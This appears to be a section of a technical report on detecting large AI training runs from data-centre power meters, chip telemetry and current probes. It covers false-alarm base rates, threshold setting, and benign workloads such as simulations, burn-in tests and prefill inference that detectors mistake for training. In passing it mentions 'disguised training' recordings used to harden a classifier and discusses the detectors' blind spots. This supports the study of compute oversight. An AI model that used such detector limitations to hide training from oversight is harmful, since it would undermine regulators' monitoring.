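Axelsson then imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. If the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2% are. Axelsson expected staff to quickly learn to ignore the alarms. More than twenty years later, the review *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in 100, and that only a few reached one in 1,000.

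The same calculation works for training. If a provider has F frontier runs and B other large jobs, and its detector has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate a, then

share of flags that are right = (d × F) / (d × F + a × B)

Suppose a provider hosts 2,010 large jobs in a year and ten of them are frontier runs. With Rahman and Tajdari's figures, the detector flags about ten frontier runs (0.989 × 10) and about 61 other jobs (0.0306 × 2,000), so only 14% of the flagged jobs are frontier runs. In the next table, the detection rate stays at 98.9% and only the false-alarm rate changes.

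| False-alarm rate | False flags among 2,000 other jobs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 9% |
| 3.06% | 61 | 14% |
| 1% | 20 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 83% |
| 0.05% | 1 | 91% |

The first row uses the 5% that worried Heim and colleagues. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5%, one-sixth of the rate Rahman and Tajdari measured.

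The number of other large jobs is an assumption, but ten frontier runs a year is generous for one provider, since Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations covers the whole world. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would include more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 above that size by the end of 2028, but these are also spread over several years and many companies. With two frontier runs instead of ten, only 3% of the flags would be correct. A provider that hosts no frontier developer would get about 61 flags a year, all of them false.

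Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's flags were correct, a measure known as precision. This is far higher than the 14% in the example above because training was much more common in their collection. The precision, detection rate and false-alarm rate together imply that about 54% of their windows contained training, while frontier runs make up 0.5% of the jobs in the example. Out of 1,000 of their windows, about 536 would contain training and 464 would not. The classifier would flag 530 of the first group and 14 of the second, so 530 of its 544 flags, or 97.4%, would be correct.

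The example also favors the detector by assuming that none of the 2,000 other jobs involves training, which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flags at any size. If 400 of them were smaller or specialized training runs, such as month-long runs for weather models, the classifier would flag nearly all of those, along with about 49 of the other 1,600 jobs. The provider would then have about 445 false flags and ten correct ones. Only about 2% of its flags would be correct, and a more accurate training detector would barely change that share.

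### From half a minute to a whole job

This calculation assumes that the detector classifies each job once, from a single 30-second window. But a month-long job produces 172,800 overlapping windows on every chip. A provider must combine them into one decision, and the result depends on how the detector's mistakes are distributed.

If the mistakes fell on windows at random, 3.06% of the windows from every honest job would be misclassified, or about 5,300 per chip in a month. A provider that reported a job after a single flagged window would report every customer. Random mistakes would still be easy to deal with, because a provider that waited until more than half of a job's windows were flagged would almost never report an honest job.

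The mistakes could instead cluster by program, with the detector flagging almost every window of a few honest programs and almost no windows of the rest. Watching a job for longer would then not help. About 3% of honest jobs would be flagged whichever rule the provider uses, so the figure of 61 false flags would be roughly right. A company whose simulation resembles training would get a flag every time it ran the program, while most customers would never get one.

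Detector errors seem to cluster on particular kinds of work. Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows and stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 to 120 seconds. If the errors came from random noise, observing for 24 times as long should have removed most of them. Kimpson's prefill results fit the same pattern, since one classifier misclassified every window of a single kind of honest work.

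Combining results can work well when mistakes are random. Kimpson and colleagues merged five-minute results from simulated data centres into one decision per day and got three false alarms in 2,000 days without a large training run. But their simulated inference has no regular rhythm, so those days could not include a program that consistently resembles training.

An average false-alarm rate of 3.06% over 537 runs could mean that nearly every program caused a few false alarms or that two programs caused all of them. The second case would be easier to fix if the provider knew which two programs were responsible, but worse for customers if it didn't. A provider could find out which case it faces by counting false alarms per program as well as per window.

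### Where to set the decision threshold

For each window, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that the job is training, and it flags the job if that probability reaches a threshold set by the user. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more training through. The user can change it without retraining the classifier.

Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training at a facility to accept more false alarms so that it misses as little as possible. They expect a provider to demand stronger evidence, because it would be flagging its own customers.

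In a hypothetical example, a provider has ten frontier runs and 2,000 other jobs. A low threshold might detect 99.9% of training with a 10% false-alarm rate, producing about ten correct flags and 200 false ones. A high threshold might detect 70% with a 0.5% false-alarm rate, producing seven correct flags and ten false ones. Raising the threshold would increase the share of correct flags from 5% to 41% and reduce the number of cases to investigate from 210 to 17.

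Axelsson's calculation shows why it is worth missing some intrusions to get fewer false alarms. In his example office, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real if the software catches every intrusion, and 58% are still real if it catches only 70% of them. Changing the false-alarm rate has a far larger effect because harmless events greatly outnumber intrusions.

A high threshold hurts detection even less when the customer is honest and the job is long. A frontier run lasts weeks, and a detector that recognized only half of the run's windows would still flag about 86,000 per chip in a month. A provider could therefore wait until flags have persisted for hours before acting. The low threshold is mainly useful against customers who hide their training or keep each session short.

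Setting a threshold is harder in practice than in these examples. Kimpson set the threshold for his retrained classifier so that at most 5% of the windows from one day's recordings of honest work would exceed it. The classifier had scored 98.8% of those windows at exactly zero, so the threshold was also zero. If the first forest identified a window as AI, a single vote for training among the second forest's 500 trees was enough to flag it.

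On decode recordings from another day, this classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of windows. A version trained on fewer kinds of training workload, with no disguised examples, flagged 5.3% under the same rule. Kimpson warns that small changes in honest workloads could shift such a classifier's results. If a provider set its threshold once, on a few recordings, its false-alarm rate could become several times higher after a customer updated its software.

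### How many honest jobs a test would need

The false-alarm rates in the lower rows of the second table are also difficult to prove. If a detector's true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n independent benign jobs is (1 − p)^n. Even if Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had made no mistakes on its 537 benign runs, the test could not have shown with the usual 95% confidence that its true rate was below 0.56%, because a classifier with that rate would make no mistakes on 537 runs 5% of the time. At about that rate, half of the provider's flags would be right.

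The test is even weaker if repeated runs of one program count as a single case. A perfect score on 59 benign programs would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A perfect score on Gargiulo and Kulp's 42 cases (17 inference models and 25 non-AI tasks) would be compatible with a rate of 7%.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, about nine flags in ten would be right. To show that the rate is no higher than that, researchers would need to test about 6,000 different benign jobs without a single false alarm. They could rent machines for thousands of small jobs, but not for thousands of jobs that each occupy 10,000 accelerators. Cloud providers already host jobs of that size, but to use them in a test, the providers would have to ask customers what each job really was.

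## Why can a simulation or a rendering job look like training?

Like training, a large simulation repeats one routine many thousands of times and has to keep its chips synchronized. The way such programs work is the best guide to how a detector would treat a climate model running on thousands of accelerators, since neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested one.

### One step of a simulation

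A simulation program usually divides space into small cells and time into short steps. Take heat spreading along a metal bar. The program stores a temperature T for each cell, and at every step it calculates

T_new(i) = T(i) + k × [T(i−1) − 2T(i) + T(i+1)]

where i numbers the cells and k depends on the metal, the size of the cells and the length of the step. Each new value needs only the old values in the cell and its two neighbours. A weather model does much the same in three dimensions, for wind, pressure and moisture as well as temperature.

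On a large machine, each chip holds one block of cells. A cell at the edge of a block has neighbours on another chip, so the chips exchange the values along their shared faces at every step. This traffic is small compared with the calculation. In a cubic block with n cells on a side, the six faces hold about 6n² of the n³ cells, which is 1.2% if n is 500. A chip can also update the cells inside its block while the face values are in transit.

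Most simulations also need a few numbers computed from data on every chip. A program that models moving air must keep its time steps short enough that nothing crosses a cell in one step, so it has to find the highest wind speed anywhere in the simulation. Other programs solve a huge system of equations at each time step. They start with a guess and improve it over many rounds, called solver iterations. In each round, they add up the remaining error across all chips to decide how to correct the guess. No chip can continue until that sum is complete, so the slowest chip sets the pace for the whole group, as it does when training software adds up gradients.

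The steps of a simulation don't always take equally long. *AbacusSummit* (2021) describes simulations of particles attracting one another on Summit, a supercomputer in Tennessee. Each time step began with a convolution, and then ordinary processors and accelerators worked simultaneously. The accelerators calculated the forces between nearby particles, which took longer as the particles gathered into clumps. A simulation can therefore have a regular rhythm that slowly changes, much as a training run's does.

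The speed of the rhythm varies far more between simulations than between large training runs. The weather model that ran on a Chinese AI cluster simulated up to 205.7 days per day of computing. If each step covered ten simulated seconds, it would finish about 20 steps a second, far faster than training does. But weather models recalculate some things less often, such as how sunlight and heat pass through the air. If this one did so every five simulated minutes, that calculation would repeat every 1.5 seconds, a normal interval for training steps. A power meter would register this only if the calculation drew noticeably more or less power than the rest of the program.

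### Power records from supercomputers

Measurements confirm that simulations cause large swings in power, though the recorded swings are mostly slow. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) analysed a year of readings from the Summit supercomputer, covering more than 840,000 jobs. Summit's power could jump by 7 megawatts, more than half its 13-megawatt peak, within tens of seconds. Shin and colleagues attribute such jumps to large programs whose parts all work in step. The building's switchboards registered oscillations of the same size at the same moments, so a meter outside the machine can detect a job's power swings. At another American centre, Zhao, Rrapaj and colleagues found a large gap between average and peak power as different scientific programs ran.

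On Summit, the largest power swings most often came about 200 seconds apart, some 200 times slower than a training cadence. However, a rhythm as fast as that of training would not have shown up in the data, because Shin and colleagues took one reading a second from each node and averaged the readings over ten seconds, which erases anything that repeats every second. They also report that 96.9% of jobs had no large swing, but they counted a swing only if power changed by more than 868 watts per node, or 38% of a node's maximum. A regular drop of 30%, the depth Kimpson and colleagues assume for training, would not have counted.

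Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, in *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, sorted about 60,000 Summit jobs from 2021 into 119 groups by the shape of their power curves. Most jobs from aerodynamics research and most from machine learning fell into the same broad category, which combines heavy calculation with high power. The power data were again ten-second averages. An operator with only such records could tell busy jobs from idle ones but would have trouble telling aerodynamics jobs from machine-learning jobs.

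Jain and colleagues measured the power draw of AMD's MI300X accelerator every one to two milliseconds, often enough to capture any repeating pattern. They grouped programs by how much time each spent at each power level. One group contained LAMMPS, which simulates molecules, and LULESH, which simulates shock waves, together with image generation, language-model inference and the training of an image classifier. When they tested a language model not already in their collection, the program with the most similar power levels was MILC, a particle-physics simulation. They did not use the order of the readings, so their method could not have detected a repeating pattern. The results do rule out a simple test based on how much power a job draws.

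Input size also affects a program's power use. A small MILC run drew little power, while a larger one fell into a different group. A provider that kept one power profile for each scientific program would therefore misjudge some runs.

Number formats are a better way to tell simulation from training if the operator can measure them, which a power meter cannot do. But not every simulation uses 64-bit numbers. The cosmology run on Frontier and a turbulence program that Jain and colleagues tested both worked mainly or wholly in 32 bits.

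Memory use is a weaker sign of training. Training fills a chip's memory with weights, gradients and optimizer state and keeps it full, but a simulation also reserves memory for its cells at the start and holds on to it. Jain and colleagues also grouped programs by how heavily they used the arithmetic circuits and the memory. A small language-model training job fell in the memory-heavy group, along with the materials-physics code LSMS and the small MILC run.

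Simulations and training should differ more in the traffic between machines. In most simulations, a chip exchanges data mainly with a few fixed neighbours, while training software combines gradients for the whole model across large groups of chips. Simulations based on Fourier transforms are harder to distinguish from training this way, because each chip exchanges large amounts of data with many others.

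### Why rendering is easier to tell apart

A renderer starts from a description of a scene's shapes, surface materials, lights and camera. For each pixel, it follows many random paths of light through the scene and averages the results. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so halving the noise takes four times the work. This is why one film frame can occupy a chip for hours.

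The machines in a render farm can work on different frames at the same time. Each takes a frame from a queue, loads the scene from storage, renders the frame, saves it and takes the next. The machines exchange almost no data, and none has to wait for the others.

In a render farm, each chip draws less power while a scene loads and more while it calculates the frame. Some frames take longer than others, so the chips soon fall out of step and their fluctuations largely cancel out. For N independent chips, total power grows in proportion to N, but the fluctuation grows only with the square root of N. With 10,000 chips, the relative swing in total power is a hundredth of the swing in one chip, so a big render farm would appear on a building's power meter as a high, nearly flat line. In training, all the chips pause together, so if each chip's power drops by 30%, the group's power does too.

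| | Training | Simulation | Film rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated unit | Training step | Time step or solver iteration | Frame |
| Typical length | About a second in large runs | Milliseconds to minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Data exchanged | Gradients for the whole model | Values along shared faces, a few global numbers | Almost none |
| Waiting | All chips, every step | All chips, at every global sum | None |
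| Usual number format | 16-bit or shorter | 64-bit or 32-bit | 32-bit |

An operator that looks only at how many chips a customer rents and how busy they are could mistake rendering for training. The chip model often distinguishes the two, because Nvidia's H100 lacks the ray-tracing circuits that speed up rendering on Nvidia's graphics products, so studios have little reason to rent it. Chips used for rendering can also rise and fall in activity together, as they do in training, when several of them split each picture. This might happen when a designer rotates a car model on screen, though such jobs rarely need thousands of chips.

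There is little direct evidence about rendering. Rahman and Tajdari's data include only 36 runs of rendering and video processing, and their benign runs averaged about three minutes, less than a single film frame usually takes to render.

### A power meter for a whole building

Kimpson and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of the cadence as a sign of training. They asked whether one power meter on a data centre's supply could reveal a training run when the operator has declared only inference. They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated the power readings.

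In the model, each training step has a high-power calculation phase, which takes up 55–80% of the step, and a low-power communication phase. There are 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second, and their length varies randomly while the rate drifts over time.

The usual way to detect a rhythm is to look for a peak at one frequency, but this works less well when the rhythm drifts. The method detected 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm, 59% when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.1 cycles per second, and 23% when it typically drifted by 0.4.

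Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a tracker from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It works on five minutes of readings at a time. The software cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly power fluctuates in each frame at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The score of the best path is

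V = (1/36) × max [ sum of L − λ × (total number of frequency steps) ]

where L is the logarithm of the fluctuation at the chosen frequency divided by the median for that frame, and λ, here equal to 1, is a penalty for each move to a neighbouring frequency. A real cadence changes slowly, so a path can follow it at little cost. In random noise the strongest frequency jumps about, and a path that chased it would lose more in penalties than it gained.

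The threshold was set so that 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run would exceed it. This gave a score of about 0.91, at which fluctuation along the path is roughly 2.5 times the median even after penalties. The tracker found every simulated run whose cadence drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% at 1.5, the largest drift tested. A benchmark that used the exact average spectrum of both kinds of load found every run, so the tracker had little room for improvement.

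The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Summit's node sensors take one reading a second, so they would have been too slow for this method even without the ten-second averaging.

For a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues combined the 288 windows into one decision. They compared each window's score with the scores of 5,000 comparison windows that had no large training run, and calculated

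p = (1 + number of comparison windows that scored at least as high) / 5,001

e = 1 / (2√p)

The rule multiplied the e-values together as the day went on and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. An ordinary window usually has an e-value below 1, which shrinks the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the rule raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%.

The same rule reacts quickly to a strong rhythm. A window that outscores all 5,000 comparison windows has an e-value of about 35, and two such windows in a row bring the product to 1,250. A benign job with a training-like cycle could therefore set off the alarm within ten minutes. No benign job in the simulated building has a strong rhythm, so the three false alarms in 2,000 days measure only how often chance fluctuations trigger the alarm.

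### Five loads that the meter mistakes for training

To see how benign jobs might behave, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five workloads that don't train a model, with 200 five-minute recordings of each. They also replaced the single score with three more elaborate decision rules. The first added up several measures of regularity, including the tracker's score. The second, a logistic regression, learned how much weight to give each measure. The third, a random forest, used the shape of the power curve. All three separated training from ordinary inference perfectly, and the researchers then set each rule's threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate on inference.

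| Load | How the researchers simulated it | Share flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete training steps whose update the program discards | Same as training | 100% by all three rules |
| Gradients without a weight update | Training with a drop of about 5% in place of 30% | 97%, 100%, 100% |
| Loop of non-AI calculations | Training with the jumps in power smoothed over half a second | 100% by all three |
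| Power-controller cycle | Square wave, 0.4 cycles a second | 100% by all three |
| Inference with periodic requests | Inference that rises and falls by half, 0.9 times a second | 100% by all three |

More data analysis would not fix the first of these mistakes. If a benign job and a training run produce power recordings with the same statistical pattern, any rule based only on those recordings will flag both equally often, so its false-alarm rate on the benign job equals its detection rate on training. The size of the swings doesn't help either, because power is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy per operation, and the meter records only the product.

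This argument holds fully for the load that discards its updates, because its recordings follow the same pattern as training. It is weaker for the other four. None of the three rules had learned from examples of these loads, and a rule that had might pick out the power controller's square wave, for instance. The controller result is also weaker because the simulated load is as strong as if every controller oscillated in step. Accelerators adjust their own speed to stay within a power limit, and Kimpson and colleagues measured a resulting oscillation of 0.31–0.45 cycles a second on a single Nvidia A100 whenever the load varied. In a large building, thousands of controllers would oscillate independently and partly cancel out, like the chips in a render farm.

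For scientific customers, the most relevant test is the loop of non-AI calculations, which isn't a recording of a simulation program. The researchers took the power curve of training and softened its edges, so it is no surprise that the rules flagged it. The result implies only that this meter will flag a simulation if its power rises and falls like that of training about once a second. Nobody has measured how many large simulations do this. The gradients-only load suggests that the drop need not be deep, since a regular fall of about 5% was enough for the meter to flag it when it ran alone.

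Measurements give some support to the training side of the model. Kimpson and colleagues took it largely from earlier work by Ko and Zhu, who based their numbers on published power readings but could compare the result with real traces only by general appearance. The inference side is based on how serving software schedules work, and nobody has compared it with measured power. The 96% and the 0.15% are therefore results for a simulated building, but the argument about identical recordings doesn't depend on the simulation.

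### Building meter or chip probe

Ansari stated that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish training from work such as climate simulation. The simulated results for a building meter agree with this, but measurements on single chips are evidence against it as a general rule. Ansari also said in April 2026 that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate, but that is now out of date.

Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work by measuring only the current supplied to one accelerator. Their non-AI tasks included Fourier transforms and sparse-matrix multiplication, the core operations of many simulations. Training stood out because of the optimizer's update, when the chip mostly waits for data from memory. During the update, the chip draws less power than in the forward and backward passes, and its power fluctuates differently.

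A building meter cannot capture this detail. The phases of training differ most clearly in fluctuations slower than 200 cycles a second, but a meter that takes ten readings a second can't record any faster than five cycles a second. The probe doesn't respond directly to fluctuations slower than 34 cycles a second, so it can detect the cadence only indirectly, from changes in the strength of the faster ones.

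The cadence is also faint on a single chip, which never pauses to wait for others. On the one A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured, it changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. It becomes strong when thousands of chips pause together. Detecting it with a building meter therefore depends on synchronization, which simulations share with training. A probe can instead use the weight update, which simulations lack.

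*Catch Me If You Can* (2020) identified which programs were running on a rack of a scientific computer, using one power sensor for the entire rack. This method requires earlier recordings of each program's power use, which a cloud operator would not have for a new customer's code.

| Where the reading is taken | What it covers | Can it separate simulation from training? |
|---|---|---|
| Building supply (Kimpson and colleagues) | Power of all chips together, 2–20 readings a second | Not if the simulation has a similar cycle about once a second; simulated data only |
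| Rack (*Catch Me If You Can*) | Power of several machines | It can identify scientific programs; no test against AI training |
| Chip telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine readings a second, including power and memory | Yes, for small Fourier transforms and many-body simulations |
| Chip supply cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Current, ten million readings a second | Yes, for single operations in a loop |

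Some newer simulations may be harder to distinguish from training, even with chip-level measurements. DeePMD, for example, uses a neural network to simulate molecules. At every time step, such programs calculate the energy of the atoms with a forward pass and the force on each atom with a backward pass. They don't update the weights, so a detector that relies on weight updates should still classify them correctly, but one that looks for alternating forward and backward passes might not. Jain and colleagues found that a DeePMD job had a distribution of power levels similar to that of a small image classifier in training.

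### Burn-in tests

Some benign jobs resemble training at every one of these points. Weak electronic parts tend to fail early, so engineers do burn-in tests, running new or repaired hardware at full load for hours or days before anyone depends on it. They can use Linpack or similar programs, but on an AI cluster they can also run an ordinary training program on standard or random data, because it strains the chips, memory and network at once. They record the speed and errors, then delete the model.

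A burn-in test of this kind is a real version of the simulated load that discards its updates, so a building meter cannot distinguish it from training. A probe on the chip would not help, because Gargiulo and Kulp's method depends heavily on the optimizer's update, which the test also performs. Telemetry would not help either, because the chips do the same work whether or not anyone keeps the result.

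A detector can correctly report training when an engineer is only testing a cluster with a model that will be deleted, and a regulator could mistake that test for a frontier run. An operator knows about tests on its own clusters, but it may know less about a customer who rents 10,000 chips and tests them for two days before starting work. Storage records could help distinguish such a test from a frontier run. Developers of large models regularly save copies of the weights so that they don't lose the whole run if a machine fails, but an engineer who plans to delete the model has little reason to do so.

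## Can a large inference fleet be told apart from training?

Inference fleets are the only common benign workload that regularly performs as many operations as a frontier training run, so an operator can't tell the two apart by size and has to look at how the machines run. Inference is usually easy to recognize when it answers people in real time, but harder when nobody is waiting for the answers or when some machines do only prefill.

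### Why a chatbot service has no steady rhythm

During decode, a server produces one token per user at each step. In *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), Nvidia engineers Mitra, Borkar and colleagues put the usual time between tokens at a few milliseconds. A decode server therefore takes more than a hundred steps a second, too many for a building meter that takes 20 readings a second to follow. The meter can register slower changes in power, but these are irregular, partly because the batch of requests keeps changing. Another cause, according to Kimpson and colleagues, is that many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token uses only some parts of the model, and the load on each part depends on what users ask.

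A fleet also runs many copies of a model on separate chips for separate users. The copies don't wait for one another, so fluctuations in their power draw mostly cancel out, as in a render farm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated inference as a single copy, so their simulated power draw is noisier than a real fleet's. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), which builds simulated power records from measured ones, likewise treats a site's power as the sum of the power drawn by many chips that switch rapidly between prefill, decode and idling.

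Inference demand is higher in the afternoon than in the early morning, and providers need spare machines for sudden bursts. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) simulated a year at a one-megawatt inference site, using request patterns published by Microsoft. Even when every server was in use, the site drew at most 80% of its rated power, because individual servers rarely reached their maximum. Such sites will probably also run below full utilization on average, since users wait longer when a site is full. A training cluster can stay near full load for weeks because it has no users waiting for responses.

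Decode usually draws less power than prefill, but the gap depends on the chip. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) ran one model with 8 billion weights on six kinds of accelerator. Decode drew roughly 50–60% as much power as prefill on Nvidia's A100 and H100, 75% as much on SambaNova's chip, and the same amount on Cerebras's CS-3. An operator who recognizes decode by its low power on Nvidia chips would therefore misjudge a Cerebras system.

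*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that decode uses nearly all the energy in inference. Power readings from a machine that runs both prefill and decode therefore mostly reflect decode, the phase less like training.

### Machines that only read prompts

More and more services run prefill and decode on separate machines, because when the two phases share a chip, a long new prompt delays other users' answers. Hao AI Lab (2025), which developed DistServe, an early system for separating the phases, reports that one large prefill can make the gaps between tokens 2 to 30 times longer. To avoid these delays, services divide their accelerators into two pools. The prefill pool reads each prompt and produces a cache of the intermediate results the model needs to continue. It sends the cache over the network to the decode pool, which writes the answer.

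Accounts differ on how far this has spread. Hao AI Lab wrote in November 2025 that almost every serious serving framework supported separate pools, and named Meta, Amazon and Perplexity among the companies using them. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls the design the industry standard and lists DeepSeek and Google's Gemini as production users. Meta's engineers, writing for PyTorch, an AI software project, describe building it for Meta's own language-model products. But Mitra and colleagues at Nvidia wrote in 2025 that complexity had limited adoption at scale, and repeated this in the 2026 conference version of their paper (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues). None of these sources gives the share of inference machines that work this way.

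Hardware makers are now designing systems that run the prefill and decode stages of inference on different machines. In November 2026, *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) announced a production system in which GPUs handle only prefill and Cerebras machines handle decode. *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads* (Peddie, 2026) describes a demonstration with the same division between Intel's GPUs and SambaNova's chips. On 1 December, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a joint design in which Nvidia racks process the prompts, according to *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (GeekRadar, 2026). The GPUs in such a system would never decode, so their telemetry would cover only the part of inference that is most like training.

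The prefill pool can be smaller or larger than the decode pool. DeepSeek used three prefill servers for every nine decode servers, according to Hao AI Lab. In simulations of one DeepSeek model, Mitra and colleagues found that the best ratio ranged from 0.5 prefill chips per decode chip when users need fast answers to 3.5 when they can wait.

A prefill pool is also not always busy. *DualScale* (2026) describes prompt traffic as bursty. In a small test, *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs, using models that reason at length before answering. The prefill GPU sat largely idle while the decode GPU was overloaded. A prefill pool resembles training most when prompts are long, answers are short and the queue never empties.

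### Work that nobody is waiting for

Offline batch jobs keep the queue full by design. For example, a company might have a model sort 50 million customer emails by topic. Bulk evaluation, in which a developer runs a new model on large sets of test questions, works the same way. Software often scores multiple-choice tests by computing the probability the model assigns to each answer, which takes only prefill. These jobs have no daily cycle, and a company that schedules them at night can remove the daily cycle from its whole fleet.

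A batch job's power use can also follow a regular cycle. If the software groups texts of equal length, every batch takes about the same time, so the server's power draw repeats with each batch. Kimpson and colleagues name busy prefill pools and bulk evaluation as benign workloads that may have a training-like cycle. They base this on simulated inference with periodic requests, which all their decision rules flagged every time.

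Whether a real fleet would set off a building meter depends on whether its servers stay in step, as training chips must. In most batch jobs, each server takes the next batch from a queue when it is ready, so the servers fall out of step and their drops in power largely cancel out. They would stay in step only if a coordinating program handed out work in rounds and waited for all the results before starting the next. Some evaluation software might do this, though its rounds would typically last much longer than a training step.

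Modern prefill software also removes some of the pauses. Mitra and colleagues describe servers that send each layer's part of the cache while computing the next layers, so the chips don't have to stop to communicate. These servers also split long prompts into chunks and start each chunk before finishing the previous one. Both techniques should flatten the power draw. The sources include no power measurements from a large prefill pool, so the cycle that Kimpson and colleagues suspect is still a conjecture.

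### Models spread over many chips

Heavy, regular traffic between machines is a sign of training, but large models also produce it during inference. Hao AI Lab reports that DeepSeek spreads its model's experts over about 256 chips for decoding, and that this adds two exchanges among all the chips to each decode step. An operator who measured only the volume of traffic inside the cluster could mistake this for training. The number of chips exchanging data is a better sign, because a frontier training run synchronizes tens of thousands of them.

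Separate pools add the traffic that carries the cache. Mitra and colleagues calculate how much data each prefill chip has to send:

bytes per second = (prompt length × cache bytes per token) / (prefill time × number of chips)

If a model with 70 billion weights needs about 330 kilobytes of cache per token, a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces 3.3 gigabytes. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed would process the prompt in about 0.44 seconds, so together they would send 7.5 gigabytes a second. To train the same model in 16-bit numbers, each copy of it would have to exchange 140 gigabytes of gradients per step. Even at one step every five seconds, that is 28 gigabytes a second, nearly four times as much. The cache also moves only one way, from prefill to decode machines, while training chips send and receive about equally.

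These are calculations, not measurements from a working service. Mitra and colleagues also calculate that existing data-centre networks can carry the cache without slowing the service.

### Operations per byte

Prefill resembles training at the level of the chip because both keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Engineers describe this with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves between memory and processor. The roofline model uses it to calculate the highest speed a program can reach:

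speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second and moves about 3.3 × 10^12 bytes a second. It can therefore reach full speed only if a program performs at least about 300 operations for each byte it moves. Below that, the chip spends part of its time waiting for data.

In decode, the chip fetches each two-byte weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is one operation per byte and the chip can reach only 0.3% of its peak speed. Serving software improves this by handling many requests together. With 32 requests, the chip uses each fetched weight 32 times and could reach about 10% of peak, though the time spent fetching each request's cache lowers this. In prefill, the chip uses each fetched weight 2,000 times for a 2,000-token prompt, well above the 300 it needs to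 reach peak speed. Training also processes thousands of tokens at once, so its forward and backward passes have similarly high intensity.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether this number could separate inference from training. They measured a range of training runs on an H100, then 286 inference configurations chosen as likely borderline cases.

| Kind of inference | Configurations | Comparison with training |
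|---|---|---|
| Image classification with ResNet models | 95 | Enters the training range as the batch grows |
| Language-model prefill (GPT-2, three sizes) | 115 | Almost identical in 32-bit numbers |
| Language-model decode (GPT-2, two sizes) | 30 | Far lower, limited by memory |
| Models converted to shorter number formats | 18 | The format shifts the intensity, though the task is the same |
| Only the forward pass of a training program | 9 | The closest to training in what it computes |
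| Image classification with vision transformers | 19 | In the training range even with one image at a time |

Of the 286 configurations, 101 (35.3%) fell inside the training range. That percentage depends on which configurations Rahman and Tajdari chose, so it does not estimate how much real inference looks like training. Prefill made up 40% of the tests and decode only 10%, although decode takes most of the time and energy in ordinary serving. Not every prefill test can have matched training, since there were 115 of them and only 101 matches of all kinds. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. The test does show that an operator who flagged every job in the training range would flag many benign ones.

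### What the readings show over time

Prefill and training can have similar average arithmetic intensity, but the average hides the main difference between them. A training chip's intensity is high during the forward and backward passes and drops at each optimizer update, which does very little arithmetic for each weight it reads and rewrites. A chip doing prefill stays at high intensity.

This is why Rahman and Tajdari's software also looks at how the readings change. It looks for repetition over intervals of 1 to 20 seconds, and measures how often a chip switches between busy and idle and the share of time it is idle. User-facing inference tends to have irregular gaps between requests, while training rarely pauses for long.

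No single measurement can settle whether a workload is inference or training. When Rahman and Tajdari replaced their random forest with logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from each measure separately, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 89.8%. The forest does better because it can use combinations of measures, such as varying power together with steady memory use.

These measures capture much of the difference that arithmetic intensity misses, but they work least well on the hardest cases. For example, a prefill server with a full queue has no idle gaps, and a batch job of equal-length texts repeats regularly.

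### A detector meets another laboratory's prefill

Kimpson ran Gargiulo and Kulp's current-probe classifier on his own recordings. All the inference examples it was trained on were prefill-style passes, so prefill should have resembled its training data. But the language model he used was not in that data and, at 168 million weights, was much smaller than the models that were.

Gargiulo and Kulp had made two versions, an unhardened one trained only on ordinary recordings and a hardened one also trained on 680 recordings of disguised training. Kimpson rebuilt both from the published recordings and applied them to his own five-second windows.

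| Kimpson's recordings | Windows | Flagged by unhardened version | Flagged by hardened version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest decode | 850 | 0% | 0% |
| Honest prefill | 170 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Decode and prefill together | 1,020 | 0.4% | 16.7% |

The combined false-alarm rate of 16.7% depends on the mix of decode and prefill, and doesn't describe either one alone. Kimpson had decided in advance that a classifier should flag no more than 20% of the honest windows, and the hardened version met that limit only because he had recorded five times as much decode as prefill. With equal amounts, the rate would have been 50%.

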